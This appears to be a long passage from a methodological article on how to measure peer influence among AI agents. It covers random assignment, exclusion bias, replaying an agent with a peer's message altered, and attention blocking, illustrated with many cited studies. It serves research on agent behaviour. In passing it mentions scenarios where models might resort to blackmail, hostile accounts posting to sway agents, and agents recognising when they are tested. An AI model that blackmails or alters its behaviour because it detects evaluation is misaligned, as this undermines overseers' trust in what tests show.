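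The Chirper.ai study by Fadaei and colleagues applied a version of the network method to deployed AI agents. It used the language of accounts two steps away as its instrument, rather than a private trait, and excluded any accounts that the agent itself followed.

The strength of this instrument varied greatly. The usual measure is the first-stage F statistic, which reflects how well the instrument predicts the peers' behaviour. A common rule of thumb requires an F of at least 10. In weeks 9 to 16, F was only 6.8, and the estimated influence was −0.79 and indistinguishable from zero. In weeks 33 to 40, F was 6,287, and the estimate was 0.07, compared with 0.02 from ordinary regression.

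Influence may have been stronger than ordinary regression suggested, but an unrecorded route could also have inflated the estimates. Chirper.ai usually drew the actions it offered from recent activity, so an agent could come across accounts it did not follow. A high F statistic doesn't show which explanation is right, because shared events would also make the instrument a good predictor.

The backstories that people wrote for the agents were not private either, because the platform showed agents short summaries of one another that drew on those backstories. No study appears to have used private traits to apply the method to deployed AI agents.

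## What can experiments with random assignment establish?

An operator who controls the agents can avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning which agents work together or what each agent sees. Random assignment is unrelated to the agents' hidden traits, so before the experiment starts, agents with different assignments differ only by chance. What the experiment can establish depends on what the operator assigns.

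| What the operator assigns at random | What the comparison measures | What may still be mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents share a repository | Whether an agent's behaviour depends on the peers it happened to get | Conditions the group shares afterwards |
| Which agents see their peers' output | The effect of seeing that output | Ranking, labels and extra text |
| Which members of a group get a new instruction | Whether its effects reach the other members | Routes other than copying, such as a slower database |
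| Which groups have contact and which work in isolation | The total effect of contact | The extra text, time and work that contact brings |

### Random peers

The best-known experiment with random peers comes from Dartmouth College, whose housing lottery also supplied the data for Glaeser and colleagues' multipliers. New students reported on a form whether they smoked, kept late hours, were tidy and studied to music. The housing office sorted the forms by sex and answers, shuffled each pile by hand and filled the rooms. Sacerdote (2001), in *Peer Effects with Random Assignment*, studied 1,589 of these students. Roommates' test scores from before college were unrelated, as expected from a fair lottery.

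Students whose roommates had a first-year grade average one point higher had averages 0.12 points higher themselves, but this association had disappeared by the final year. If a roommate joined a fraternity or sorority, the student was about 8 percentage points more likely to join one too. In two-person rooms where both joined, 27% of pairs chose the same house, compared with 5% expected by chance. Roommates had no detectable effect on each other's choice of major.

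The lottery rules out similar students having chosen each other, but a noisy building could still have lowered both roommates' grades. Sacerdote found that the association persisted among students in the same dormitory, and that a student's grades were unrelated to those of a randomly chosen student on the same floor. This makes a shock to the whole floor an unlikely explanation, but doesn't exclude a shock to one room. The 0.12 is also not the size of one roommate's effect on the other, because each can influence the other.

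*Peer Effects from Alcohol Use Among College Students*, by Kremer and Levy, lists more causes that roommates share after the lottery, such as a resident adviser or a teaching assistant who grades generously. Kremer and Levy avoided these by using traits that students had before they met, which a shared room or teacher couldn't have changed. Among 903 students at a large state university, men whose roommate had drunk alcohol in high school had college grade averages about a quarter of a point lower. This is an effect of the roommate's trait, but it isn't necessarily imitation, since the men may have merely lost sleep rather than copied the drinking.

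With AI agents, an operator can measure a more useful trait in advance, each agent's habit rate for the behaviour. Suppose half the agents insert the pause in 80% of isolated runs and half in 20%, and the operator pairs them at random. If agents with an 80% partner then use more pauses than similar agents with a 20% partner, the partners caused the difference. Because the pairing is random, a slow database is equally likely to affect either kind of pair. Like the network method, this one needs agents that differ, so it doesn't work with ten identical copies.

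Large random groups also tend to look alike. The average habit rate of nine randomly chosen peers varies only a third as much as that of one agent, and Angrist warns that estimates relying solely on such chance differences suffer from weak instruments. An operator can make the differences larger by deliberately filling some groups with high-rate agents and others with low-rate agents, then randomly assigning each remaining agent to a group.

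Random assignment determines only which peers are available. Gao cites an experiment in which researchers grouped students to help the weaker ones, who instead formed closer bonds with each other and did worse. Agents in a randomly composed repository can likewise choose whose files to open. Comparing agents by their assigned repository remains valid, but comparing them by the files they read reintroduces self-selection.

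### Exclusion bias

Even perfectly random assignment leaves the negative correlation described earlier, which arises because no agent can be its own peer. Suppose two of four agents always insert the pause and two never do, and the operator pairs them at random. An agent that inserts the pause can be paired with one other agent that does and two that don't, so its partner inserts it a third of the time. An agent that never inserts the pause has a partner that does two thirds of the time. The agents appear to do the opposite of their partners, although none has influenced another.

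Caeyers and Fafchamps (2023), in *Exclusion Bias and the Estimation of Peer Effects*, derive the size of this bias. Suppose the operator randomly divides many separate pools of L agents into groups of K, and the analyst compares agents only with others from the same pool. With no peer influence at all, the regression of an agent's behaviour on its peers' average then gives

−(L − 1)(K − 1) / [(L − K)L + (K − 1)]

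| Pool size (L) | Group size (K) | Apparent peer effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | −0.33 |
| 20 | 2 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 5 | −0.25 |
| 20 | 10 | −0.82 |
| 100 | 10 | −0.10 |

Moderate imitation could therefore go unnoticed in an experiment that splits each pool of 20 agents between two repositories. A permutation test deals with this by comparing the real groups with imaginary ones that have the same bias. The analyst reshuffles the agents into imaginary groups within their pools thousands of times, calculates the coefficient each time, and checks whether the coefficient for the real groups is unusual.

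Caeyers and Fafchamps also built an estimator that corrects for the bias and applied it to golfers playing in random groups of three and Chinese schoolchildren sharing computers in random pairs. Golfers did better when their playing partners did better, an effect that would not have appeared without the correction. The pupils did worse when their partners did better, perhaps because they competed for the computer. Both results depend on the assumption that no shock affected only some of the groups in a tournament or classroom. The permutation test cannot rule out such shocks either, since a slow database would make the members of a real group more alike than those of an imaginary one.

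### Random exposure to peers' output

An operator can assign what agents see of their peers instead of assigning the peers themselves. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) describes a design in which agents look at titles and abstracts and decide which scientific papers to read in full. Some agents also see how many earlier agents in their community selected each paper, with counts starting at zero. The others see no counts but receive the papers in matching orders, so a paper's place in the list can't explain a difference between the two conditions. But the agents that see counts also get a paragraph explaining them, so the treatment includes both the counts and the explanation.

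*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) reports an experiment on a simulated social platform. In each run, 12 agents with different personas spent six rounds writing short posts about one policy question, such as whether platforms should label AI-made content, and voting on each other's posts. Agents in the control runs saw only the topic. In the feed runs, each agent saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes from other agents. Four small open models, four topics and four random seeds gave 64 matched pairs of runs.

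The feed made the agents' final posts more similar in wording. On a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1, average similarity rose by 0.0082 (95% interval 0.0043 to 0.0121). In three larger models, it rose by 0.0109 over 48 pairs of runs. These effects on wording are small. The feed also made agents on one side of each question slightly less likely to keep their view, but that result came mainly from one model and did not clearly recur in the larger ones.

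Random assignment shows that the feed caused the convergence, but not which part of the feed did. Agents in the feed runs saw their peers' posts, ranked by likes, and had more text to read than the control agents. Ranking may contribute because it can show every agent the same popular posts. Usman and Williamson propose adding an unranked feed to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of seeing peers' posts. A feed of news excerpts on the same topic could also show the effect of simply reading more text.

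Another part of their experiment did match exposure. They compared the influence of one hostile account with that of four, but the 12 agents received 60 views of hostile posts in total in both cases, so four accounts could not have an advantage simply by posting more. On a scale from −3 to +3, the difference between the two cases in how far the agents' opinions moved was +0.057 in the smaller models and −0.040 in the larger ones. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

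An agent may not read a message it is sent. In the pilot for *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents on a team received a notice when a peer posted and had to call a tool to see the post. Thirty-six agents submitted their work straight after their first test run, and the notice reached them only once they had decided to submit. None of them read the message, so their behaviour couldn't show whether reading it had an effect. The researchers then attached the notice to the latest tool result before the agent saw that result.

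When agents are randomly assigned a message but can choose whether to read it, the safe comparison is between all agents assigned a message and all agents assigned none, because the agents that choose to read may also be more careful. If the assignment can affect behaviour only through reading, it can serve as an instrument for estimating the effect of reading. For example, if the two groups differ by 6 percentage points and 30% of the agents assigned a message read it, the average effect on those readers is 6/0.3 = 20 points. This estimate could be wrong if merely being notified that a peer has posted something changes an agent's behaviour, for example by making it hurry.

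### Treating only part of a group

Statisticians call it interference when one participant's treatment affects another's outcome. Most drug trials don't have this problem, because one patient's pill has no effect on another patient. Among interacting agents, interference is often what the researcher wants to measure, but it makes the usual comparison between treated and untreated agents unreliable.

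Suppose agents insert the pause in 30% of cases, and the operator instructs five of the ten agents in each repository to prefer pauses. Those five then insert it in 80% of cases. The other five see the pauses, and their rate rises to 50%. The two groups differ by only 30 points, although the instruction raised the rate by 50 points among the agents that received it. The operator can measure both effects by comparing these repositories with others in which no agent gets the instruction. The rise from 30% to 50% among the uninstructed agents is peer influence, provided that the extra pauses did not also slow their tests.

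In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) simulated a network of about 20,000 agents and tested messages urging them to vote. One message also gave the number of users likely to vote and listed accounts the agent followed that planned to vote. When every agent received this message, turnout was on average 5.6% higher than when none did, and stated intentions to vote were about 4 percentage points higher by the last round before the election. In other runs, they extended the message to 20%, then 40%, then 80% of the agents. The gap in intentions between agents who had received the message and those who had not was consistently smaller than the gap between messaging every agent and messaging none.

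Shirani and Bayati attribute the shortfall to untreated agents following their treated contacts. Timing may also have contributed. The message's effect grew over 30 rounds, but half of the treated agents in the gradual runs received it only for the last ten. A cleaner test of peer influence would compare the untreated agents in those runs with the agents in runs where no agent received the message.

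### Isolated agents and agents that write alone

Comparing interacting agents with an isolated control group measures the total effect of contact. The control group also shows how similar agents are without contact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a branch (a separate line of work in a repository). Because they all started together, a shared habit seems likelier than copying, and isolated runs could confirm this.

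The isolated agents must have the same job as the agents that interact. Anthropic also had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in software, and compared them with agents that searched separately. The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens (small units of text), compared with 6.5 million for the separate agents. The group could also search anywhere, while the separate agents were told to focus on core directories. Within those directories, the two approaches found a similar number of flaws per token, so the totals are weak evidence about the forum's value.

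Contact usually gives agents more to read and write, which can change them whether or not a peer is involved. SocCogEval, an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, shows how much this can matter. In each run, eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same prompt and settings acted as a committee dividing a budget. The two scenarios were a community grant and a company's move to AI. Half the copies received a private brief with one set of priorities, and the other half received a private brief with another.

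In the interacting runs, the agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds, always within their own half of the committee. In the brief-only runs, they did nothing between the first and last measurements. In the solo runs, each agent reasoned about the budget alone for 30 rounds, with the same memory system and as many model calls as in the conversations.

The main outcome was drift in personality scores, which had nothing to do with budgets. Each agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after, which gives five scores between 1 and 5. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in those scores.

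| | Community grant | Move to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average drift, brief only | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Average drift, writing alone | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Average drift, conversation | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Conversation minus brief only | 0.917 (p = 0.0008) | 0.912 (p = 0.0039) |
| Writing alone minus brief only | 0.688 (p = 0.016) | 0.713 (p = 0.008) |
| Conversation minus writing alone | 0.230 (p = 0.14) | 0.200 (p = 0.39) |

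Agents with peers shifted their answers by about 0.9 points, but agents with no peers shifted by at least three quarters as much. Without the solo runs, one would have attributed the whole shift to peers. The remaining gap of about 0.2 points was not statistically significant. A partner may still have some effect, since both estimates of the gap are positive and their 95% intervals reach 0.48 and 0.51. However, Zheng and colleagues matched the number of calls but not the amount of text, so longer conversations could account for part of the gap.

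The estimated effect also depends on the baseline. Agents with no brief and no activity drifted by about 1.19 and 0.98 because the model's answers vary from one draw to the next. The brief seems to have made the answers more stable. Compared with agents that had neither, the brief and conversation together had an effect of only 0.492 and 0.646. The researchers also repeated the questionnaire with the randomness switched off. The brief-only agents then gave the same answers both times, while the interacting agents drifted by 1.227 and 1.094, so the conversations did change the agents' context in a lasting way. The researchers did not repeat this test for the solo agents.

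Drift also doesn't establish imitation, because it measures how far agents moved from their own earlier answers, and two partners could both drift a long way without becoming more alike. A smaller analysis addresses imitation more directly. Every five rounds, the agents stated their views on the budget, and the researchers measured how much more each agent's wording overlapped with its own half of the committee than with the other half. In the conversations, the difference grew between rounds 5 and 30, from 0.059 to 0.087 in one scenario and from 0.040 to 0.067 in the other. It also grew in conversations between agents without briefs, but stayed flat or fell among the solo agents. Writing alone evidently changes an agent without making its wording more like its group's. This is better evidence of copying than the questionnaire, although the researchers devised the measure afterwards and it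 covers vocabulary, not decisions.

Among the ten coding agents, an agent with an empty history is a poor comparison for one that has read an hour of messages. A better control would have as much to read and do. It could write its own notes, or receive equally long messages that describe the same failing test but never mention a pause. Replay controls for even more by changing only one message.

Zheng and colleagues also tried five other models, and for each one, conversation had a positive average effect compared with the brief alone. For DeepSeek-V3, however, the interacting and brief-only runs used different provider model names, so the comparison may partly be between two models.

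### Why a run counts as one observation

Interference also reduces the amount of evidence an experiment provides. Suppose an operator tries an old prompt in five repositories and a new one in five others, with ten agents in each. The first agent in each repository has a 50% chance of inserting the pause under either prompt, and the other nine copy whatever it does. By chance, all ten agents insert the pause in one repository with the old prompt and in four with the new one.

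An analyst who counts agents compares 10 out of 50 with 40 out of 50. If the agents were independent and each had a 50% chance of having the habit, a gap this large would arise about once in a billion experiments, so the analyst will be almost certain that the prompt worked. But the prompt did nothing, and only ten agents made their own decision. Counting repositories gives one out of five against four out of five, and a gap at least that large arises by chance in 11% of such experiments.

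Copying is rarely so complete. If the correlation between agents in the same run is ρ, then N agents in groups of k carry about as much information about an average as

N / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent agents. With 100 agents in groups of ten and ρ = 0.2, that is 36. Zheng and colleagues estimated correlations in drift between −0.079 and 0.129 in their runs. At the highest value, 40 agents count as 21.

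Oddly, that highest value comes from brief-only runs, in which the agents had no contact. The two estimates for interacting runs were −0.079 and 0.034. With five to eight runs behind each, these figures are too imprecise to show whether conversation made the agents' drift more correlated. The better reason to count runs is that the design lets one early remark affect everyone in a conversation, so an analyst can't assume that the agents' results are independent.

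Counting runs also makes the statistics simple. In the community grant scenario, each of the eight interacting runs had a higher average drift than any of the five brief-only runs. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five, and only one puts the eight highest together. If conversation had no effect, each division would be equally likely, so the one-sided p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. With three runs in each condition, there are only 20 divisions, and even a perfect separation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10. An operator who wants a p-value below 0.05 from this test needs at least four runs per condition. Adding agents to each run makes its average steadier but can't replace additional runs.

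The runs must also be separate from each other. Agents in one run could influence agents in another through a shared memory file, or through a public wiki like the one OpenAI's test agents found, and those runs would then not count as independent trials.

### From the laboratory to deployment

Random assignment establishes what caused a difference in the experiment, but agents at work may face quite different conditions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, audited 42 studies that simulate human societies with language models. PIMMUR stands for six requirements: varied profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control by the researcher, unawareness of the experiment's purpose, and realism. Of the 34 studies they could assess, only three met all six.

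For research on copying, the most troubling problem is that agents may know what an experiment is testing. Zhou and colleagues showed five models from 2024 and 2025 the studies' instructions and asked what each experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 47.6% of cases. An agent that recognises a classic conformity experiment may conform because its training text describes people doing so. Asking a model directly may overstate how often it would notice unprompted, but in one experiment that Zhou and colleagues repeated, agents cited the theory under test in their reasoning.

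Zhou and colleagues also repeated an experiment on herd behaviour. In the original, a model was told how many others had chosen each answer. In the new version, the agent had to work out the others' opinions from a round-table discussion, and it followed the majority much less, in some configurations not at all. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original effect was probably an artefact. But the redesign both hid the purpose of the experiment and made the majority's opinion harder to discern, so the agent may have followed the majority less because it was unsure what the others thought.

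They criticize claims about people but accept that simple simulations are useful for studying mechanisms. An experiment on how AI agents treat one another needs to resemble the agents' deployment rather than human society, so some of the six requirements no longer apply. Identical profiles are not a flaw if the deployment also runs identical copies, and agents that choose software packages by download numbers do see counts of what others chose.

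The most direct way to give agents little reason to suspect a test is to experiment during their ordinary work. An operator with many repositories could randomly choose which ones hide the agents' unfinished changes from each other for a week, and leave the tasks, tools and instructions unchanged. Agents in the chosen repositories would still lose their peers' bug fixes, as isolated agents do, so even this comparison would not measure copying alone.

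## What is learned by rerunning an agent with a peer's message changed?

Replay restarts an agent from its saved context and can alter a single message, whereas hiding a repository's unfinished changes alters many things for the agent at once.

### The procedure

Suppose a coding agent reached the failing test with this message from a peer in its context: "A two-second pause before opening the database fixed this for me." The agent then added the pause. To measure how much the message mattered, the operator would:

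1. Restore the context, and any files the agent could open, as they stood just before the agent responded to the message.
2. Make a second version in which the peer writes that it is still looking into the failure.
3. Run the agent many times from each version, with the same model and settings.
4. Count the runs in which the agent adds the pause, and compare the two rates.

Suppose the agent adds the pause in 124 of 200 runs with the original message (62%) and in 58 of 200 runs with the altered one (29%). The estimated effect is 33 percentage points, and its standard error is

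√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.29 × 0.71/200) = 0.047

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 24 to 42 points. With only 20 runs of each version and counts of 12 and 6, it would run from about 1 to 59 points. Both intervals cover only chance variation between runs from this one context. A claim about the agents in general needs many saved contexts, preferably from many repositories.

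The two rates are enough to measure the message's influence, but they don't settle what would have happened in the original run, since the agent might have added the pause anyway. If the message never discourages an agent from pausing, then 33/62, or 53%, of the runs that contain the pause contain it because of the message. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to work out what would have happened in one particular run. Software can pick each piece of text by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the operator saves those random numbers and reuses them with the edited prompt, the replay gives a single answer for that run. The answer depends on the sampling method, because another method with identical probabilities could pair the original and replayed outcomes differently.

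### What the comparison assumes

An agent rerun with a peer's message changed should be compared with a rerun in which nothing was changed, despite the extra cost, because its behavior can vary between runs anyway. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this variation can be. In the experiment, agents played Werewolf, a game in which seven players try to vote out two hidden werewolves. The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day, then replayed each day with one player's statements reworded, for example in simpler or more polite language. When they replayed a day without changing any text, 14% to 16% of the other players' votes still differed from the original game. Rewording changed this share by at most a few percentage points, and no effect remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Without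 the unchanged replays, most of the ordinary variation would have looked like an effect of wording.

The model in the Werewolf games can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero (temperature controls how random the sampling is). In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a chatbot's own earlier replies with neutral text and checked whether its final answer got better or worse. They selected 60 replacements with large effects and ran each three times at temperature zero. Only 43 gave the same result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times.

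Restarting an agent may also change its behaviour. To account for this, *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores and continues the run in the same way for the agent's original action and the altered one, with five continuations of each. Before changing anything, the software repeats every recorded action and checks that the environment returns exactly the same observations.

The saved context has to be complete, including the system prompt, tool results and any notes the agent loaded. It must also come from early enough in the run. If the agent has already written "try a pause first" in its own notes, deleting the peer's message leaves the peer's idea in place, and the estimated effect will be too small.

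The rerun should use the same model version that made the original decision. If the developer has since updated the model, comparing replays with the original and altered messages is still fair, but the result describes the new model. If an operator replays many contexts unchanged and the decisions rarely match the original ones, that is a warning sign.

The altered message must also be one a peer might plausibly have sent. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports on edits to models' written reasoning in scenarios where they might resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or context, had almost no effect. Sentences the same model generated afresh at that point changed its plans more often. The models tended to ignore or quickly override text that didn't fit. An agent might likewise disregard an artificial message from a peer, and it would then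 seem harder to influence than it is.

One remedy is to rerun the peer too and use a different message that it produces. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method called C3 that keeps the earlier history fixed and samples alternative messages from one agent. But a sampled message may differ from the original in more than the pause. If the peer now recommends a retry loop, the replay compares a pause with a retry loop, and the effect may be larger than if the pause were compared with no advice.

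Deleting a message also shortens the context. To check whether this mattered, Li, Li and colleagues replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to the original length. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one. Length made almost no difference, but the experiment replaced a model's own replies, so an operator should repeat the check with messages from peers.

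### What happens when two models disagree

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compared, on a large scale, decisions made with and without a peer's message. It used seven models with publicly released weights and three tasks: judging whether a text was sarcastic, judging whether its sentiment was positive, and answering yes-or-no common-sense questions.

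In the first round, two models separately labelled each text ten times and briefly explained each answer. In the second round, one of them, the judge, saw one of its own answers and an opposing answer from the other model, the peer. It then decided again, also ten times. The influence score is

P(judge gives the peer's label after seeing the peer) − P(judge gives that label alone)

If a judge never answered "sarcastic" when working alone but did so in seven of ten runs after seeing that the peer had answered "sarcastic", the score is 0.7. The researchers averaged such shifts over many texts and recorded shifts away from the peer's label separately as "backfiring".

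Among pairs of the larger models, most influence scores were above 0.5, and many exceeded 0.75. Scores depended more on the judge than on the peer. Across models and tasks, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.19 when grouped by judge and 0.10 when grouped by peer. Google's Gemma 27B was the easiest to influence, with averages of 0.78 to 0.89, even though it almost always gave a text the same label in all ten solo runs. So an agent with a very stable habit rate may still be easy to influence.

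Judges backfired, meaning they moved away from their peer's answer, in about 15% of cases for sarcasm, 12% for common sense and 7% for sentiment, and in more than 40% for some pairs. A judge that backfires is influenced by its peer but isn't imitating it. However, the judge also sees its own answer, which may explain much of this result. Suppose a judge answers "sarcastic" half the time when alone. The researchers then show it one of its own "literal" answers beside the peer's "sarcastic", and it repeats "literal" every time. Its rate of "sarcastic" has fallen from 50% to zero, which counts as backfiring even if the judge would have repeated the displayed answer whatever the peer wrote.

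Laustsen and colleagues tested one pair on the sarcasm task with the judge's own answer removed:

| Judge | Peer | Own answer shown? | Influence | Backfiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | Llama 70B | Yes | 0.13 | −0.58 |
| Qwen 72B | Llama 70B | No | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 72B | Yes | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 72B | No | 0.53 | −0.23 |

Qwen's resistance depended almost entirely on seeing its earlier answer. Llama's scores barely changed without it, so Llama may really have moved away from the peer's view on some texts. Chance also contributes to the measured shifts. If a judge had a 50% chance of choosing each label in both rounds, its rates over two sets of ten runs would still differ by about 18 percentage points on average. These differences don't cancel out when upward and downward shifts are counted separately.

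The main scores cover only cases in which the two models disagreed, so they overstate how often a peer's message changes an answer in ordinary use. If two agents disagree on 20% of tasks and the influence score is 0.6 on those tasks, the message changes the answer on about 12% of all tasks. The scores also give each pattern of disagreement equal weight, however common it was. Two copies of the same model could disagree only on texts to which that model gave both labels, so same-model and mixed pairs were compared on different texts.

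The experiment also had no condition in which the judge saw its first answer and decided again without a peer. A check on cases of agreement suggests that this omission matters for at least one model. On 369 sarcasm texts, Llama 8B and Llama 70B had given the same label in every solo run. After reading that the larger model agreed with it, Llama 8B gave that label 83 percentage points less often. The peer had not argued for the other label, so something about the second prompt probably caused the change. Most of the other models were stable when their peers agreed.

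### Looking inside the model

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer each of 2,400 questions over several rounds. In the debate condition, each agent read the others' latest responses. In the reflection condition, which was the missing control, each agent reconsidered the question just as many times but saw only its own response.

They used three open models with roughly eight to ten billion weights, so they could read the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from many runs. Their measure was

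m = log P(peer's answer) − log P(agent's previous answer)

An increase of 1 in m multiplies the odds of the peer's answer over the agent's old one by about 2.7. Showing Qwen3.5-9B only its peers' final answers raised m by 0.59, and showing it their reasoning without the final-answer line raised m by 1.31. Reasoning often makes the answer obvious even without that line, so the answer itself may account for some of the 1.31 increase.

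The sender's label also affected m. When the researchers presented a peer's text as the agent's own previous opinion, m shifted in that text's favour by 0.75 to 1.30, depending on the model. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt changed m by less than 0.04. A replay should therefore keep the original sender's name on an altered message, or it will change both the content and the apparent sender.

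Batra and colleagues then left the prompt intact and stopped the model from using part of it. Language models process text through a series of layers. In an attention layer, the model calculates how much each earlier piece of text should contribute to the processing of the current one. The researchers set the contribution of the disagreeing peers' messages to zero for all the text that followed. They compared the result with replacing the messages by neutral filler of the same length:

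share removed = [m(normal) − m(blocked)] / [m(normal) − m(filler)]

The researchers also took agents that later changed their answers, stopped them before they had written any new reasoning, and made them answer at once. This showed how often the model already preferred the new answer.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that allow blocking | 8 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 42 of 42 |
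| Share of peer effect removed | 80% | 132% | 117% |
| 95% interval | 75–84% | 122–144% | 111–123% |
| Changed answers already preferred, debate | 65% | 52% | 49% |
| Changed answers already preferred, reflection | 22% | 35% | 13% |

A share can exceed 100% because blocking the messages can lower m below its value with filler. If m is 2.0 normally, 0.5 with filler and 0 with the messages blocked, the share is (2.0 − 0)/(2.0 − 0.5), or 133%. Batra and colleagues read such values as "all of the effect". Blocking an equally long part of the agent's own earlier response increased the peers' effect by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma, so the reduction from blocking the peers' messages isn't a general result of hiding text.

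The remaining fifth in Qwen probably passed through its other 24 layers, which carry information forward in a running summary that this method can't block. Someone who looked only at attention in such a model would underestimate peer influence. An operator who wants to know whether a message mattered learns little more from blocking than from a well-designed deletion. Blocking can confirm that the effect came from the model processing the message, without the risk that an edited prompt reads oddly, but it puts the model in a condition that never occurs in ordinary use.

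The forced answers show that in many debates the agent's preference had shifted before it wrote any of its own reasoning, so that reasoning is a poor guide to why it changed its answer. This is also a reason to start reruns from a point before the agent has begun to respond.

Researchers can also inspect a model's internal state without altering it, but this is less reliable. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect agreement in the internal activity of three open models as pairs of copies talked. Within single conversations, the classifier's reading reversed direction at more than half of the turns on average, although the models' stated positions changed much less often. When a model changed its stated position, the reading changed to match only later. Averages over many conversations tracked stated agreement well,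 but an operator investigating one incident has only one conversation to examine.

### Effects through later turns and other agents

So far, the replay has stopped at the agent's next decision. It therefore measures a message's direct effect, which is how the message changes that decision while everything else stays as recorded. The total effect also includes changes that come through other agents and later turns.

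Suppose agent 1 recommends the pause to agents 2 and 3, and agent 3 also reads agent 2's code. Agent 2 adds the pause 62% of the time with the recommendation and 29% of the time without it. Agent 3 does so at these rates:

| | Agent 2 added the pause | Agent 2 did not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 has agent 1's message | 70% | 50% |
| Agent 3 does not have it | 60% | 30% |

In the recorded run, agent 2 added the pause. If the operator deletes the message from agent 3's context and leaves agent 2's code alone, agent 3's rate falls from 70% to 60%, a direct effect of 10 points. If agent 1 had never sent the message to anyone, agent 2 would have added the pause less often too. Agent 3's average rate is then

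with the message: 0.62 × 70% + 0.38 × 50% = 62%

without it: 0.29 × 60% + 0.71 × 30% = 39%

The total effect is about 24 points before rounding, more than twice the direct effect. To estimate it, the operator has to restore the whole group, remove the message everywhere and let every agent continue.

Keeping later messages as recorded can also make the conversation incoherent. A peer might write "your pause works for me too" to an agent that never added a pause in the replay. Li, Li and colleagues let the chatbot write new replies but kept the user's later messages unchanged, and they note that a real user might have responded differently. Their estimates therefore include changes in the chatbot's later replies, but not the user's reactions to them.

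In the Werewolf experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues reworded one player's statements, then let all the agents continue through the day's discussion, the vote and the following night. Their estimates are total effects within one day and exclude effects on later days. To reduce noise, they kept everything before the first reworded statement the same across replays. The 4,335 replays cost about $195, but a day of software development is much longer than a day of Werewolf, so replaying it would probably cost more.

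Effects measured over one step may not predict effects over longer runs. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studied agents that search for documents over several steps. The researchers deleted one document from a list of ten results, kept everything before that point identical and replayed the rest of the search. A document's usefulness in isolation did not predict its effect on the whole search. Repeated exchanges can also bring a group much closer to agreement than a single exchange does. In a longer version of the experiment by Batra and colleagues, between 94% and 99% of initially divided groups agreed after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% after twelve rounds of reflection.

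Even a rerun of the whole group doesn't show how a message had its effect. The pause might spread because agents read about it, or because the first few pauses slow the shared tests and make further pauses necessary. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) proposes a mathematical way to divide an action's total effect between agents' later behaviour and changes in the environment. An operator could approximate this by rerunning the group with test times held at their original values.

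Deleting messages one at a time can miss influence when several peers have given the same advice. Suppose an agent adds the pause 62% of the time if it sees at least one of two recommendations, and 29% of the time if it sees neither. Deleting either message alone has no effect, but deleting both lowers the rate by 33 percentage points. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes CAR, a method that handles such cases with Shapley values, which average a message's contribution over every order in which the messages could be added. Here, each recommendation would receive 16.5 points. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of messages, so with ten messages, deleting them all is a more practical first step.

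### Models available only through an interface

An operator who rents a closed model can replay its decisions without access to its weights, because the operator's software supplies the text. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) used only prompts, which told a model its previous answer and the percentage of its peers that had answered the opposite, then asked for its final answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually changed its answer only when more than 70% of peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini could change when a minority did. Varying the percentage reveals thresholds that comparing a message with no message would miss. However, the models are old, and a reported percentage is quite different from a colleague's code.

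Liu (2026), in *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, tested messages between five GPT-4o agents with different personas. Over ten rounds, the agents rated gender stereotyping in occupations from a general instruction, with no particular text to judge. At intervals, they received the average of their peers' ratings. Liu measured how far each agent's rating moved from its previous position, which already included some of the peers' average, and divided this by the movement of isolated agents. The ratio was 0.803 when agents received peers' ratings, 0.978 when they received no messages, and 1.082 when they received irrelevant Wikipedia text of the same length, so extra text alone did not make the agents steadier.

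The ratio still doesn't measure copying alone. Each message also repeated the agent's own previous position and specified how much weight to give it. As Liu acknowledges, an agent that merely repeated itself would lower the ratio. The right control would be a message without the peers' ratings. With three agents instead of five, the ratio rose to 1.14, which is also hard to explain as simple imitation.

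In a smaller test, Liu switched the peers' ratings on and off between rounds. The agents moved by an average of 0.046 with the ratings and 0.116 without them, with no lasting change. For agents like these, the prompt seems to contain everything a replay has to restore. If agents keep notes or edit shared files, those also carry a peer's influence, so the operator has to restore them too.

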